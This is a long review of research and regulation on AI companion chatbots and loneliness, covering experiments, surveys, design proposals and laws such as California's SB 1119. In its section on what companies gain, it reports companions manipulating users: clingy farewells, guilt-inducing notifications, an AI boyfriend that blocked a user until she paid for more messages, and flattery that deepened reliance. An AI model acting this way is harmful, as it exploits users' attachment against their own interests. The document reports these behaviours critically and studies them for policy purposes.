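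Most of this research measures loneliness, the unpleasant feeling of having less social connection than one wants. Loneliness is narrower than well-being, since people can become less lonely without becoming more satisfied with their lives.

### Relief after a fifteen-minute chat

The most favourable results come from *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). The team built its own companion, Jessie, on OpenAI's language models and recruited participants from online panels. Many participants had never used a chatbot. De Freitas also led the research on Replika's 2023 update.

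In the first experiment, people spent 15 minutes chatting with Jessie, chatting with another participant, using YouTube or doing nothing. Another group chatted with Jessie after the researchers told them it was a person. Everyone rated statements such as "I feel left out" on a 100-point scale before and after.

| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
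| Chatbot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chatbot that people took for a human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Another person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |

Loneliness fell by about 0.25 standard deviations in the chatbot group, a small effect. The researchers concluded that the chatbot worked as well as a human partner and better than YouTube, where the fall was not statistically significant. Both conclusions are weakly supported because the groups were so small. Based on the means and test statistics in the paper, the chatbot reduced loneliness by 3.7 points more than YouTube did, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 8. For the comparison with a human partner, the interval runs from about 6 points in the chatbot's favour to 7 points in the human partner's.

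The researchers excluded about half of their 601 recruits for failing a comprehension check. Most had gotten one confusing question wrong, and the results held when the team included them.

A later, much larger and more informative experiment, with 1,381 people, compared three chatbots that used the same GPT-4 model with different instructions. The caring companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal, unemotional assistant reduced it by 2.1. A bot that would only convert units, do sums and correct grammar made no detectable difference. Because the researchers assigned the bots at random, the companion's manner must have caused most of the extra reduction in loneliness.

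This supports Abboud and colleagues on warmth, at least for how people feel straight after a chat. It fits less well with their finding about emotional abilities. People felt far more "heard" by the companion, which scored 71 out of 100, than by the assistant, which scored 25. One of the statements behind that score was "The chatbot put itself in my shoes". This statement could describe warmth or emotional skill, and the experiment varied the two together. Fifteen minutes with an unfamiliar bot also couldn't reveal much about the unequal relationship that, on the Surrey account, makes emotional skill harmful.

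De Freitas and colleagues worried that asking about loneliness at the start might have affected the answers at the end, so they ran another experiment in which 713 people answered only afterwards. Those who had chatted with the companion averaged 25.6 for loneliness, compared with 36.9 for those who had the limited bot. Participants who talked to a caring chatbot and then answered questions about loneliness could still have guessed that it was meant to make them feel less lonely.

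In the week-long experiment, 314 people finished seven daily chats with a version of Jessie that remembered earlier conversations. Their loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. This relief came back each day but didn't build up over the week. Loneliness also gradually fell among 362 people who only filled in a daily questionnaire, and the gap between the groups did not grow. The researchers suspected that the daily check-ins themselves felt caring.

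According to the working paper's summary, the companion "consistently reduces loneliness over the course of a week", which readers could easily take to mean a lasting improvement. The abstract of the journal version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), refers more precisely to "momentary reductions in loneliness after use".

### Two weeks with a chatbot, a stranger or a journal

Li, Dunn and colleagues tested whether the relief lasts. According to UBC's *Texting a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), they randomly assigned 296 first-semester university students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted another first-year student they didn't know, some chatted with "Sam", a bot the team had designed as an ideal supportive friend, and the rest wrote one sentence in a journal. The students completed the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a standard questionnaire, before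 the study and on day 15.

Loneliness fell by around 9% among students who texted a person and by around 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students felt slightly less negative after chatting with Sam, the chatbot, than others did after writing in a journal, but after two weeks they were about as lonely as the journal writers.

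The bot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students sent it about as many messages as they sent to a person. But they showed much less empathy towards Sam than towards another student, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it. The Replika users Dogruel's team interviewed were content with a relationship in which they gave little. If Li is right, they may have needed to give more support without realizing it.

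The trial didn't test that explanation. A simpler one is that a fellow student can become a friend, or at least tell the participant about a party. Petrova (2026) reports in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* that a third of the participants in the human group exchanged contact details at the end. Very few of the others kept talking to Sam.

The comparison also favoured the human partners because the pairs had met briefly in the laboratory before they began texting. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a paper on how people bond with companions, makes the same objection and adds that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. If it did not, the comparison is a poor test of what a companion can do.

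The trial also doesn't rule out a lasting effect from Sam. With roughly 100 students in each group, the researchers could easily have missed a benefit of 0.2 standard deviations, about what De Freitas and colleagues found after each daily chat. Most of the students weren't very lonely to begin with, so they had little room to improve.

Two other long trials also found little effect on well-being. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), people used Replika or played word games every day for three weeks, and Replika had no significant effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships. This is unusually direct evidence about Replika, but the researchers had asked people not to tell it anything sensitive, which may have limited both the comfort and the harm it could do.

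*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week experiment with 981 people. The researchers varied whether participants typed or spoke to a chatbot, and whether the conversations were personal. Neither made a significant difference to loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. Everyone used a chatbot, so the experiment can't show how using one compares with not using one. People who used it more each day were lonelier and socialised less, but the researchers didn't assign the amount of use, so the reason may be that lonely people talked to it more.

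### Following people for a year

Folk and Dunn, who had both worked on the two-week trial, also ran a 12-month study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026). They surveyed 2,149 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia up to four times, asking each time about the previous four months.

When people's social use of chatbots increased, they tended to report more emotional isolation four months later. More isolated people also tended to use chatbots more later on. Folk told 404 Media that both effects were small and similar in size. Folk wouldn't call the pattern a spiral, because other changes in people's lives could have made them both lonelier and keener on chatbots.

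The researchers found that breakups, house moves and other major life events didn't lead to more chatbot use, according to PsyPost, so these events are unlikely to explain the link. A slow falling-out with friends would be harder to rule out.

The result also depended on the measure. Emotional isolation was measured with a single question. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly reduce their sense of connection. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn explains that one would not expect chatbot use to reshape a person's whole self-image within months. This is plausible, but Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory, and a result that appears on one of two measures could also be partly due to chance.

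Another reason for caution is that fewer than half of the participants (979) answered all four surveys. "Social use" also included asking for advice on life decisions as well as seeking company, so many of the 26% to 30% of people who reported it at any one time probably never thought of the chatbot as a companion.

### Reddit users before and after joining a Replika forum

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, looked for changes in what people wrote on Reddit rather than in their questionnaire answers. This is a different study from the one about RedNote posts on companions that shut down. They found 3,451 Reddit users who had written "my Replika" or "my Rep". They took each person's first post or comment in a Replika forum as the starting point, then collected everything that person had written on Reddit in the year before and the year after.

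People who take up Replika may already differ from other people, so the researchers used matching. They estimated each person's probability of being a Replika user from their earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress, then compared people with similar probabilities. After matching, they had 1,984 Replika users and three comparison groups of about 6,000 each. One group posted in forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT, one in forums about voice assistants such as Alexa, and one in forums about films or cute animals.

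Next they used *difference-in-differences*, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. In an invented example, lonely posts rise from 2.0% to 2.3% of Replika users' posts and fall from 2.0% to 1.8% of the comparison group's. The estimated effect is 0.3 − (−0.2) = 0.5 percentage points. The method removes any fixed difference between the groups, but it assumes that both would have changed by the same amount if nobody had used Replika.

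The table gives the estimates, apparently in percentage points, for the share of posts that software labelled as showing each kind of distress.

| Kind of distress | Compared with general chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with other Reddit users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.44 |
| Depression | +1.28 | +1.83 | +1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | +1.39 | +0.95 | +0.61 |

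All nine estimates are statistically significant. By another calculation in the paper, Replika users' lonely language ended up between 63% and 106% higher than it would otherwise have been. This difference comes mostly from a decline in lonely language among the comparison groups. Replika users' own lonely language rose by only 0.03, while it fell by 0.43, 0.47 and 0.30 in the three comparison groups. Replika might have prevented a similar decline among its users, or the groups might not have been as similar as the matching suggested. The result for suicidal thoughts is more worrying, because Replika users' own figure rose by 0.12.

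The choice of starting point creates other problems. Someone may use Replika for a year before posting about it, so the "before" period can include time when they were already using it. Every post in a Replika forum also falls in the "after" period by definition. People often discuss loneliness in those forums, so unless the researchers removed forum posts, joining one would make a person's writing look lonelier even if their life hadn't changed.

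The study's timing may also have affected its results, because the search for Replika users began with posts from January 2023, a month before Luka removed erotic role-play. Anyone who first joined a forum to mourn a changed companion would appear in the study as a person whose mental health worsened after taking up Replika. The harm would be real, but it would come from the company's decision rather than from companionship, a distinction that matters most to Abboud and colleagues. Leaving out everyone who joined in the first half of 2023 would be an easy way to check for this.

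The software is another source of error. It classified about 90% of test posts correctly, but posts expressing loneliness are rare, so most of the posts it flags can still be false positives. If 1 post in 100 truly expresses loneliness, and the software is right about 90% of both lonely and other posts, it will flag about 11 of every 100 posts, of which only about one will be lonely.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 companion users, whose accounts suggest both good and bad effects. One man rehearsed with a chatbot because his conversations with a friend kept fizzling out, and said it helped him organize his thoughts. A young woman felt she no longer needed friends because "Replika is enough for me". She said she had tried to put human contact first but usually ended up alone in bed, chatting.

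### What people want from the chatbot

The effect of a companion may depend on why someone uses it. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI. They asked six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging, so their measure is closer to general well-being than those in most of this research. They also collected chat histories from 237 people, containing more than 460,000 messages. The paper has since appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour*.

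A survey that records only people's main reason for using chatbots will miss a lot of companionship. Companionship was the main reason for 11.8% of users, but 51% described their favourite chatbot as a friend, a partner or something similar, and nearly all of the donated histories contained at least one companionship-like conversation.

People whose use was more intensive reported higher well-being overall. But at the same intensity, people who mainly wanted companionship scored 0.48 points lower than others. (The paper calls its coefficients standardised, but the baseline of about 4.6 suggests that the well-being scores are on their original scale.) The gap was smaller but still clear when the researchers identified companionship from people's descriptions of the relationship or from their chats.

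Zhang and colleagues also found that the gap widened with heavier use, because heavier use went with higher well-being only among users with other purposes. For those users, each additional standard deviation of intensity went with 0.30 points more well-being. For companionship users the figure was 0.30 − 0.31 = −0.01, which is practically nothing, so heavy companionship users were no worse off than light ones.

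Among people who mainly wanted companionship, each additional standard deviation of self-disclosure to the chatbot went with about 0.30 points *less* well-being (0.08 − 0.38). In the donated chats, conversations where people disclosed a lot were often about emotional distress, and 18% touched on suicidal thoughts. People in trouble have more to confide, so their low well-being may have come first. Neither pattern was statistically clear when the researchers used people's own descriptions of the relationship instead of their stated main purpose.

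The survey questioned each participant only once, so it has the same weakness as the survey of 610 people by Abboud and colleagues. It also included only people who had used Character.AI for more than a month and tried at least three characters. This left out people who had one devoted relationship from the start, as many Replika users do.

### People with little human support

People with few friends might benefit most from an AI companion because they have more need for company, or they might be harmed most because they have less to draw them back to other people. The evidence on this is limited and contradictory.

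In the Character.AI study, users with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to seek companionship and confided more in their chatbots. But companionship didn't appear to make up for a small social network. If it did, the link between having few friends and low well-being should have been weaker among companionship users, and the researchers found no sign of that. They estimated the difference at 0.07, with an interval from −0.14 to 0.28, so a moderate difference in either direction is still possible.

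Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), goes further than the data. The study didn't measure any worsening, and it didn't find that companionship use was associated with a larger drop in well-being among people with small networks.

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in the Chinese city of Guangzhou, had more hopeful results. Older people who used AI for company were less lonely than those who didn't, and the difference was larger among people with less human contact. Among the users, however, those who depended on the AI emotionally were lonelier. This was also a one-off survey, and its sample was not random.

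Age could explain part of the contrast with Character.AI. A retired person who lives alone and can't easily go out gives up little human contact by talking to a chatbot in the evening, while a 20-year-old might be giving up time with friends. In the terms of Interdependence Theory, the older person has worse alternatives, so the same companion adds more to their life. They would also be more vulnerable if the company withdrew it.

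Feeling supported by a chatbot may both reduce and increase the same student's loneliness. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* reports a survey with three rounds, in which students who felt more supported by chatbots in the second round were less lonely in the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, and that anxiety predicted more loneliness. This resembles the opposing chains that Abboud and colleagues propose, although the harmful one runs through social anxiety instead of power. The researchers could not get a stricter model to work that would have separated changes within a person from lasting differences between people, so the students who felt supported may have been different from the start.

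Dunn considers it unknown whether chatbots help severely lonely people. She compares chatbots to potato chips, which are worth eating if one is starving and there is nothing else, but shouldn't replace proper meals. Her trial can't answer the question because its participants were new students, who are surrounded by potential friends.

### How these results can all be true

The studies disagree less than their titles suggest, partly because they asked people at different times and compared them with different things.

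| Study | People | Comparison | When researchers measured the outcome | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues, one chat | 1,381 | Assistant or very limited bot | Right after 15 minutes | Loneliness down 8.7 points out of 100 with the companion |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | 676 | Daily questions only | After each chat | Down about 6 points each time, with no build-up |
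| Li and colleagues, from UBC | 296 | Another student, or a journal | Day 15 | Down about 2% with the chatbot or journal, 9% with a student |
| Folk and Dunn | 2,149 | Changes in use over time | Every four months for a year | Slightly more isolation after more use |
| Yuan and colleagues | 1,984 Replika users | Similar Reddit users | Over the following year | More language of distress, relative to others |
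| Zhang and colleagues | 1,131 | Users with other purposes | Once | Well-being 0.48 points lower |

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chat lowers someone's loneliness by 6 points for the evening, but chatting gradually replaces time with friends, which raises the person's usual loneliness by 1 point a month. If they start the year at 35, a chat in the first week will lower their loneliness to 29, and a chat a year later will lower it from 47 to 41. An experimenter who measured loneliness before and after each chat would find a benefit every day, while a researcher who surveyed the same person two Januaries in a row would find harm. Both would be right, and the person might well feel that the chatbot was the only thing that helped.

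Nobody has shown that AI companions crowd out friends. The year-long results are compatible with this, but the randomised trials lasting two to four weeks found neither lasting relief nor a rise in loneliness. Those trials may have been too short to detect the effect.

The choice of comparison matters as much as the timing. Using a chatbot compares well with being alone but poorly with talking to a friendly student. The fair comparison depends on what the user would otherwise be doing. That surely varies, and a person awake at 4 a.m. rarely has someone friendly to talk to.

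Researchers have also measured different aspects of life. Gupta, Saxena and Kataria's study of simulated emotional intelligence, the one that Petrova described, treats personal and social well-being separately, and found better mental health alongside weaker offline relationships. A researcher who combined the two into a single score might have found no effect at all. (The participants in the survey by Masterson and colleagues were satisfied with their chatbot partners, which is something else again.)

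Chatbots can also support human contact. In another experiment by Dunn's group, people thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have with someone. Those who prepared for it with an AI were more likely to go through with it than those who used the AI for something unrelated. The man in Yuan's interviews whose conversations fizzled out used AI in much the same way, to rehearse.

The term "dependence" is similarly confusing. Abboud and colleagues link one kind of reliance to higher well-being, while the Guangzhou researchers link emotional dependence to loneliness. The second may be closer to craving, although the Guangzhou team devised its own measure and says it needs further checking. The review of 12 studies that Dolan reported found no proof of true attachment or a distinct addiction. Twelve studies are too few to settle either question, and the lack of proof doesn't make individual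 users' distress less real.

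## What app makers and regulators could do with the findings

Abboud and colleagues address their practical advice to app developers, who they say should add protective features that increase users' self-confidence, coping strategies, self-worth and benevolence, and adopt "a collaborative model with consumers". The abstract names no features, so the ones described here are illustrations rather than the study's proposals. "Benevolence" is the least clear of the aims. It is listed as a quality of users, so it probably means their kindness towards other people or themselves.

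This advice only partly fits the results. Abboud and colleagues trace the harm to the AI's emotional abilities and the company's control, but most of their advice is about strengthening the user. Only the collaborative model addresses the company's power, and none of the advice directly addresses the AI's emotional abilities.

### Helping users feel less exposed

An app could build self-confidence by helping the night-shift worker rehearse a difficult conversation with a colleague, then encouraging the worker to have it. Greater self-confidence would probably weaken the link between power imbalance and vulnerability. Someone who trusts themselves to manage without Mara can know that a company controls her and still not feel very exposed.

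However, the colleague might become a friend, and the worker would then have a better alternative to Mara and depend less on her. According to the study, dependence on a warm companion protects people, so the feature could remove some of that protection along with some of the risk. A trial would have to measure dependence, vulnerability and well-being separately to find out which effect is larger.

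To help users develop coping strategies, the app could ask them on an ordinary day to write a short plan for a bad one. The plan would cover whom to call, what has helped before, and what to do if the companion changes or goes offline. This would address the last step, from vulnerability to lower well-being, because users who felt vulnerable would have something to do about it.

The app could also suggest human support when someone sounds distressed. If it offers a hotline number right after a user confides something painful, the user may feel rebuffed and say less next time. A trial should check whether users kept confiding in the app, as well as whether they contacted anyone.

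An app that tries to build users' self-worth can easily end up flattering them instead. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that she had described herself to her companion as someone who gave up easily. It replied that backing away was "a very smart thing to do", and she came to trust it more and ask for its judgement more often. She may have felt better about herself, but she also became more reliant on the companion.

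Pointing to things the user has done would be sounder than general praise. Poonsiriwong and colleagues drew mock screens on which an app invites a user who has grown more confident with people to consider ending the AI relationship. The last screen lists the conversations the user has started and the friendships they have kept up. If this worked, users would be less afraid of losing the companion. But the app would have to record a lot about their friends, and some users would feel that the app was trying to get rid of them. A trial could compare such a list with general praise and measure which group's self-worth held up better on days without the app.

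To encourage benevolence, Mara could suggest that the worker check on a friend who is ill. If Li is right that people need to give support as well as receive it, this might help more than another hour of being comforted, again by making the loss of Mara less frightening. But companions already ask users to care for them, and a company could claim to follow this recommendation by selling a bot that asks for more care. A trial should therefore count only kindness to people.

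### Giving users a say

A collaborative model would address an earlier step in the explanation, the link between company control and perceived power imbalance. At a minimum, a company could warn users before it changes a companion's personality. Warnings can backfire, though, since even a hint of change seemed to unsettle people in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. Warning users before every bug fix could create the worry it was meant to prevent, so a company would need to test changes on volunteers first to find out which ones users notice.

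Letting users choose between the old and new versions would give them more actual power. But keeping an old model running costs money, and the old version may be the dangerous one. Offering both versions for a fixed period, such as three months, would be cheaper, and the company could exclude any version it had withdrawn for safety reasons. A trial could compare different lengths of overlap.

Letting users export their chats and character descriptions would make it easier to move to another provider. With better alternatives, users would depend less on the company and have less to fear from it. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found a risk in keeping such records. One user described as an addiction the habit of repeatedly loading archived conversations and letters into a chatbot and watching the companion "glitch, and die again".

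In the roughly 800 Reddit posts the team read closely, people who had ended the relationship themselves were more likely than others to write as though it was over. This is weak evidence that choosing an ending brings closure, because people who choose to leave may have been less attached or had more support. A company could also test whether a warning helps people who export their companion's data. It could offer export to everyone but tell only a randomly chosen half that another model will not reproduce their companion. Researchers could then count how many people in each group were still trying to recreate their companion three months later.

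A company could also set up a panel of users to advise on changes. Volunteers would probably resemble the people who post on forums, and quieter users might want something else. The study measured *perceived* power imbalance, so a panel with no influence could improve users' scores while leaving them just as exposed. The company could check for this by counting the decisions that the panel changed.

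Chen and Hiniker suggest that a companion should match the level of intimacy that the user shows instead of always raising it, and should accept a breakup gracefully. A developer could remove a companion's pleas but keep its warmth, so that Mara would still ask about the bad knee but never claim to have been lonely without the worker. The standards body IEEE published a recommended practice on emulated empathy in June 2026, according to *Intimate Functionality*, a Tech Policy Press article by the chair of the practice's working group. Companies can ignore the practice, but those willing to follow it could use it as a starting point.

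### How to run the trials

The version of Mara without pleas would be the most informative to test, because it separates the companion's pleas from its warmth, to which Abboud and colleagues attribute opposite effects. If they are right, users who get this version should see less power imbalance and feel less vulnerable, while enjoying the warmth as much as before. If well-being falls instead, Kuletskaya's explanation, that the same quality brings both comfort and unease, would look more likely.

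A company could test advance notice most easily when it already plans to change its companions, by telling a random half of its users two weeks ahead. Researchers would survey both groups before the notice, just after it, a week after the update and three months later. The survey just after the notice would measure any anxiety the notice itself caused. Researchers would need to include people who had deleted the app, or they would miss those who minded the change most. Some users in the other group would read about the update on Reddit beforehand, which would make the notice look less effective than it was.

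To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations at the usual significance threshold, such trials need about 16 / *d*² people in each group. That is 1,600 per group for a difference of 0.1, and about 4,400 for 0.06, the size of the beneficial effect in the invented long-chain example. The maker of a large app could recruit that many companion users in an afternoon, but academics would struggle to.

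Companies already run experiments like these. A bot that begs people to stay may well increase time in the app, so the main measures of success would have to be well-being, contact with other people and ease of leaving. The company should name these measures before the trial begins.

### What companies gain when users can't leave

Some of the qualities that make money are also ones the study found to be good for people. Replika advertises its warmth and availability. The first words on its website, as quoted in Public Citizen's *Counterfeit Companionship* (2026), include "Always here to listen and talk". *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026), a study of young adults with AI partners, found that always-available support was a key reason they stayed. A company that competed on these qualities alone could do well without harming anyone.

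App makers have less incentive to offer export and easy goodbyes, because these help paying customers leave. Chen and Hiniker's diary and interview study, published in September 2026, gives some idea of what happens when a product makes leaving harder. One of its 16 participants decided to delete her app after an exam, and the farewell conversation made her "second-guess everything". When she logged in years later for the study, the companion told her it had missed her. Another participant tried to leave the app Kindroid but went back because its characters waved and moved their faces as they talked. A third, visiting her human boyfriend in another city, got phone notifications from her companion asking why she wasn't with it.

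The clearest link to money came from a woman whose AI boyfriend would block her during arguments until she won him back. The app gave her a fixed number of free messages a day, and arguments used them up quickly, so she had to pay for more.

Chen and Hiniker call such interface designs *relationship-based deceptive patterns*. These designs use people's urge to build and maintain relationships to get them to act in the product's interest rather than their own. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) describes a loop in which emotional reliance keeps people using the chatbot, which deepens their reliance.

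Their paper states that these companions are "designed to hold onto users tightly", but the data can't establish that. The researchers saw what the chatbots wrote and heard what users felt, but had no evidence of what the developers intended. Six of the 16 participants used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude or DeepSeek. A chatbot may end every message with a question because people rated such replies highly in training, and a jealous character may be following a user's own script. The companions also didn't hold onto everyone. Six of the relationships had ended by the time of the interviews, four of them within three months.

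The effect on users may be the same, though, whether or not anybody planned it. English-language companion apps have more than 68 million monthly users, according to Autonomy Institute's *Me Myself and AI* (2025). If clingy farewells kept even 1 in 100 of them from leaving when they wanted to, that would be more than 680,000 people.

### What Stanford and Ofcom have added

In *AI Companions*, a report for Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, Linthicum and six co-authors (2026) argue that companions should be places to practise human connection, not replacements for it. This is close to the Replika study's advice on self-confidence. They also ask companies to resist the temptation to maximise engagement and to share data with academics, who could study it more independently. The large trials described above would need that kind of partnership.

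The report grew out of a November 2025 workshop that Stanford organised with Anthropic, the maker of Claude. OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and Character.AI also took part. Their presence probably made the discussion better informed, but it also meant that companies that would have to follow any new rules helped to shape the discussion. The report treats its main question, the net effect of companions on people and society, as unknown.

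The study describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category", so a law that covered only apps like Replika would miss people who have fallen in love with ChatGPT. Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) likewise found no meaningful policy distinction between AI companions and other chatbots that people use for companionship.

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, published *Artificial Intimacy*, a discussion paper with supporting research, on 24 November 2026. It covers how people in the UK use AI companions and what this could mean for online safety. A discussion paper can't create duties, and Ofcom's powers over AI companions are narrow. According to Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation*, the Online Safety Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, doesn't search multiple websites or databases and can't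 generate pornography. A manipulative companion could meet all three conditions and so fall outside the Act. Any wider powers would have to come from the government and Parliament.

Ofcom can act where pornography is involved. In January 2026 it opened an investigation into whether Novi Ltd properly checked the ages of people using its character chatbot, which had between 100,000 and 300,000 monthly users in the UK, according to SCL's *Ofcom investigates AI companion chatbot service* (2026).

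### What the law already requires

California's first companion chatbot law, *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026 (Perkins Coie, *California Companion Chatbot Law Now in Effect*). It covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions such as customer-service bots. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. They must also disclose that the chatbot is artificial, although for adults this applies only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know are minors to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

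That law would not have stopped the 2023 Replika update. Luka could have told every user that the companion was artificial and kept an excellent suicide protocol, and still changed the companion's personality overnight.

The second law goes much further, but for children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September 2026. It bears the name of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after ChatGPT gave him tips, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), makes most of the duties apply from 1 July 2027. By default, a child will be able to chat for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day, without push notifications and without the chatbot drawing on past conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take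 reasonable measures to prevent a companion from doing any of the following with a child:

- claiming to be conscious or capable of emotion
- expressing romantic interest
- encouraging reliance on it for emotional support
- discouraging breaks, or suggesting that the child needs to come back often
- asking for gifts or purchases as necessary to keep the relationship going

Several of these rules deal with what Abboud and colleagues call emotional abilities, and the last deals with how a company can profit from attachment. The woman who paid to continue her arguments was 23, so that last rule would not have protected her. The ban on encouraging emotional reliance is harder to reconcile with the study, which found one kind of dependence to be good for users, though lawmakers may reasonably be more cautious about children.

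(Lecher reports that operators must alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law is looser than that. If the threat is credible and imminent, the operator may instead give the child direct access to a crisis helpline.)

The provision of SB 1119 that comes closest to addressing company control requires a risk assessment before any "substantial modification", meaning an update that materially changes how a companion works. Replika's 2023 update would probably have qualified. But the assessment covers dangers to children, and operators don't have to warn users or consider how losing the old version would affect them.

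The law could itself cause the kind of change that upsets people. An operator that does not determine users' ages must apply the children's protections to everyone, and can lift the default settings only for users it knows to be adults. As a result, some adults using such an app may lose their companion's memory of them from July 2027.

The table sets these laws beside the main ones elsewhere.

| Law | Applies from | Main protection | Limits on changing or ending a companion |
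|---|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | November 2025 | Reminders that the companion isn't human, and a self-harm protocol | None |
| California's SB 243 | January 2026 | Disclosure, a self-harm protocol and breaks for known minors | None |
| California's SB 1119 | July 2027 for most duties | Time limits and restrictions on emotional appeals, for children | A child-safety assessment before major changes |
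| EU AI Act | February 2025 for banned practices, August 2026 for disclosure | A ban on seriously harmful manipulation, and disclosure that a chatbot is AI | None specific to companions |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | May 2018 | Control over personal data | None, but users can take some data with them |

The Bennett School (2025) at Cambridge argued that the EU AI Act does not fully cover AI companions. The Act's rules on emotion recognition apply to biometric data such as faces and voices, not to what people type, and its bans on the practice apply only in workplaces and schools. Its general ban on manipulation applies elsewhere too, but a regulator would have to show significant harm, which is difficult when the research is this unsettled.

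The GDPR may be more useful to someone who wants to leave the app. It entitles people to a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided. This should include the worker's messages to Mara, though perhaps not Mara's replies. It does not include the model that generated those replies.

Italy's data protection authority used the same law against Luka. It intervened in 2023 over risks to minors, before Luka removed erotic role-play, and in 2025 it fined the company €5 million over its legal basis for using people's data and its lack of age checks. Neither action protected adult users from the company's changes to their companions.

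### The case for stronger duties

The law therefore covers disclosure, minors and self-harm in some detail but hardly addresses a company's power over a relationship that already exists. An adult who has spent two years with a companion has no general right to advance notice of changes to it.

The argument for such a right doesn't depend heavily on the Surrey study. Experiments and several real updates show that these changes can distress people. A single user has no bargaining power, and users who can't take a companion elsewhere can't easily punish the company by leaving. There is also a precedent for stopping companies from exploiting romantic hope. Chen and Hiniker recount that the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Match Group, which had used "someone likes you" messages to sell dating subscriptions. The resulting order restricted deceptive advertising and required simpler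 cancellation.

One objection is that adults should be free to choose their companions. Some people want a jealous or melodramatic character, just as some people like sad films, and one of Chen and Hiniker's participants picked an app because it allowed explicit images. Participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed about how far companies should restrict erotic role-play and emotional intimacy for adults. The objection is a good argument against extending all of SB 1119's restrictions to adults, but a poor one against notice or export, which give them more choice.

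Some duties would cost companies much more than others. Sending a message two weeks before an update costs almost nothing, while running an old model for a few thousand devoted users could be expensive, and outside audits burden small developers most. In April 2026 the California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 1119 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026) opposed that bill unless legislators amended it, though it also called the bill an important step in the right direction. Legislators did soften the text. Earlier versions required a risk assessment every year and a public report by the attorney general, according to the bill's history on CalMatters (2026). The final version, which OpenAI supported, requires an assessment only before a company releases a new or substantially changed chatbot, and lets the attorney general request audit reports for cause.

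The causal evidence is weak, which matters most for rules about companions' emotional abilities. Nobody has shown that toning down a companion's displays of feeling makes adults better off, and banning those displays could take away something that comforts lonely people. The Virginia report describes documented harms as "correlated with" chatbots and calls the scientific evidence on minors limited. Regulators could reasonably wait for trials before regulating how affectionate an adult's companion may be.

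Requiring advance notice needs much less evidence to justify it, because the requirement would do little harm if the theory behind it were wrong. A legislature could require companies to tell users about planned changes to a companion's personality beforehand and give them time to save their chats. The rule would need an exception for emergencies. A company that discovers its companions are encouraging suicide should change them that day and explain afterwards.
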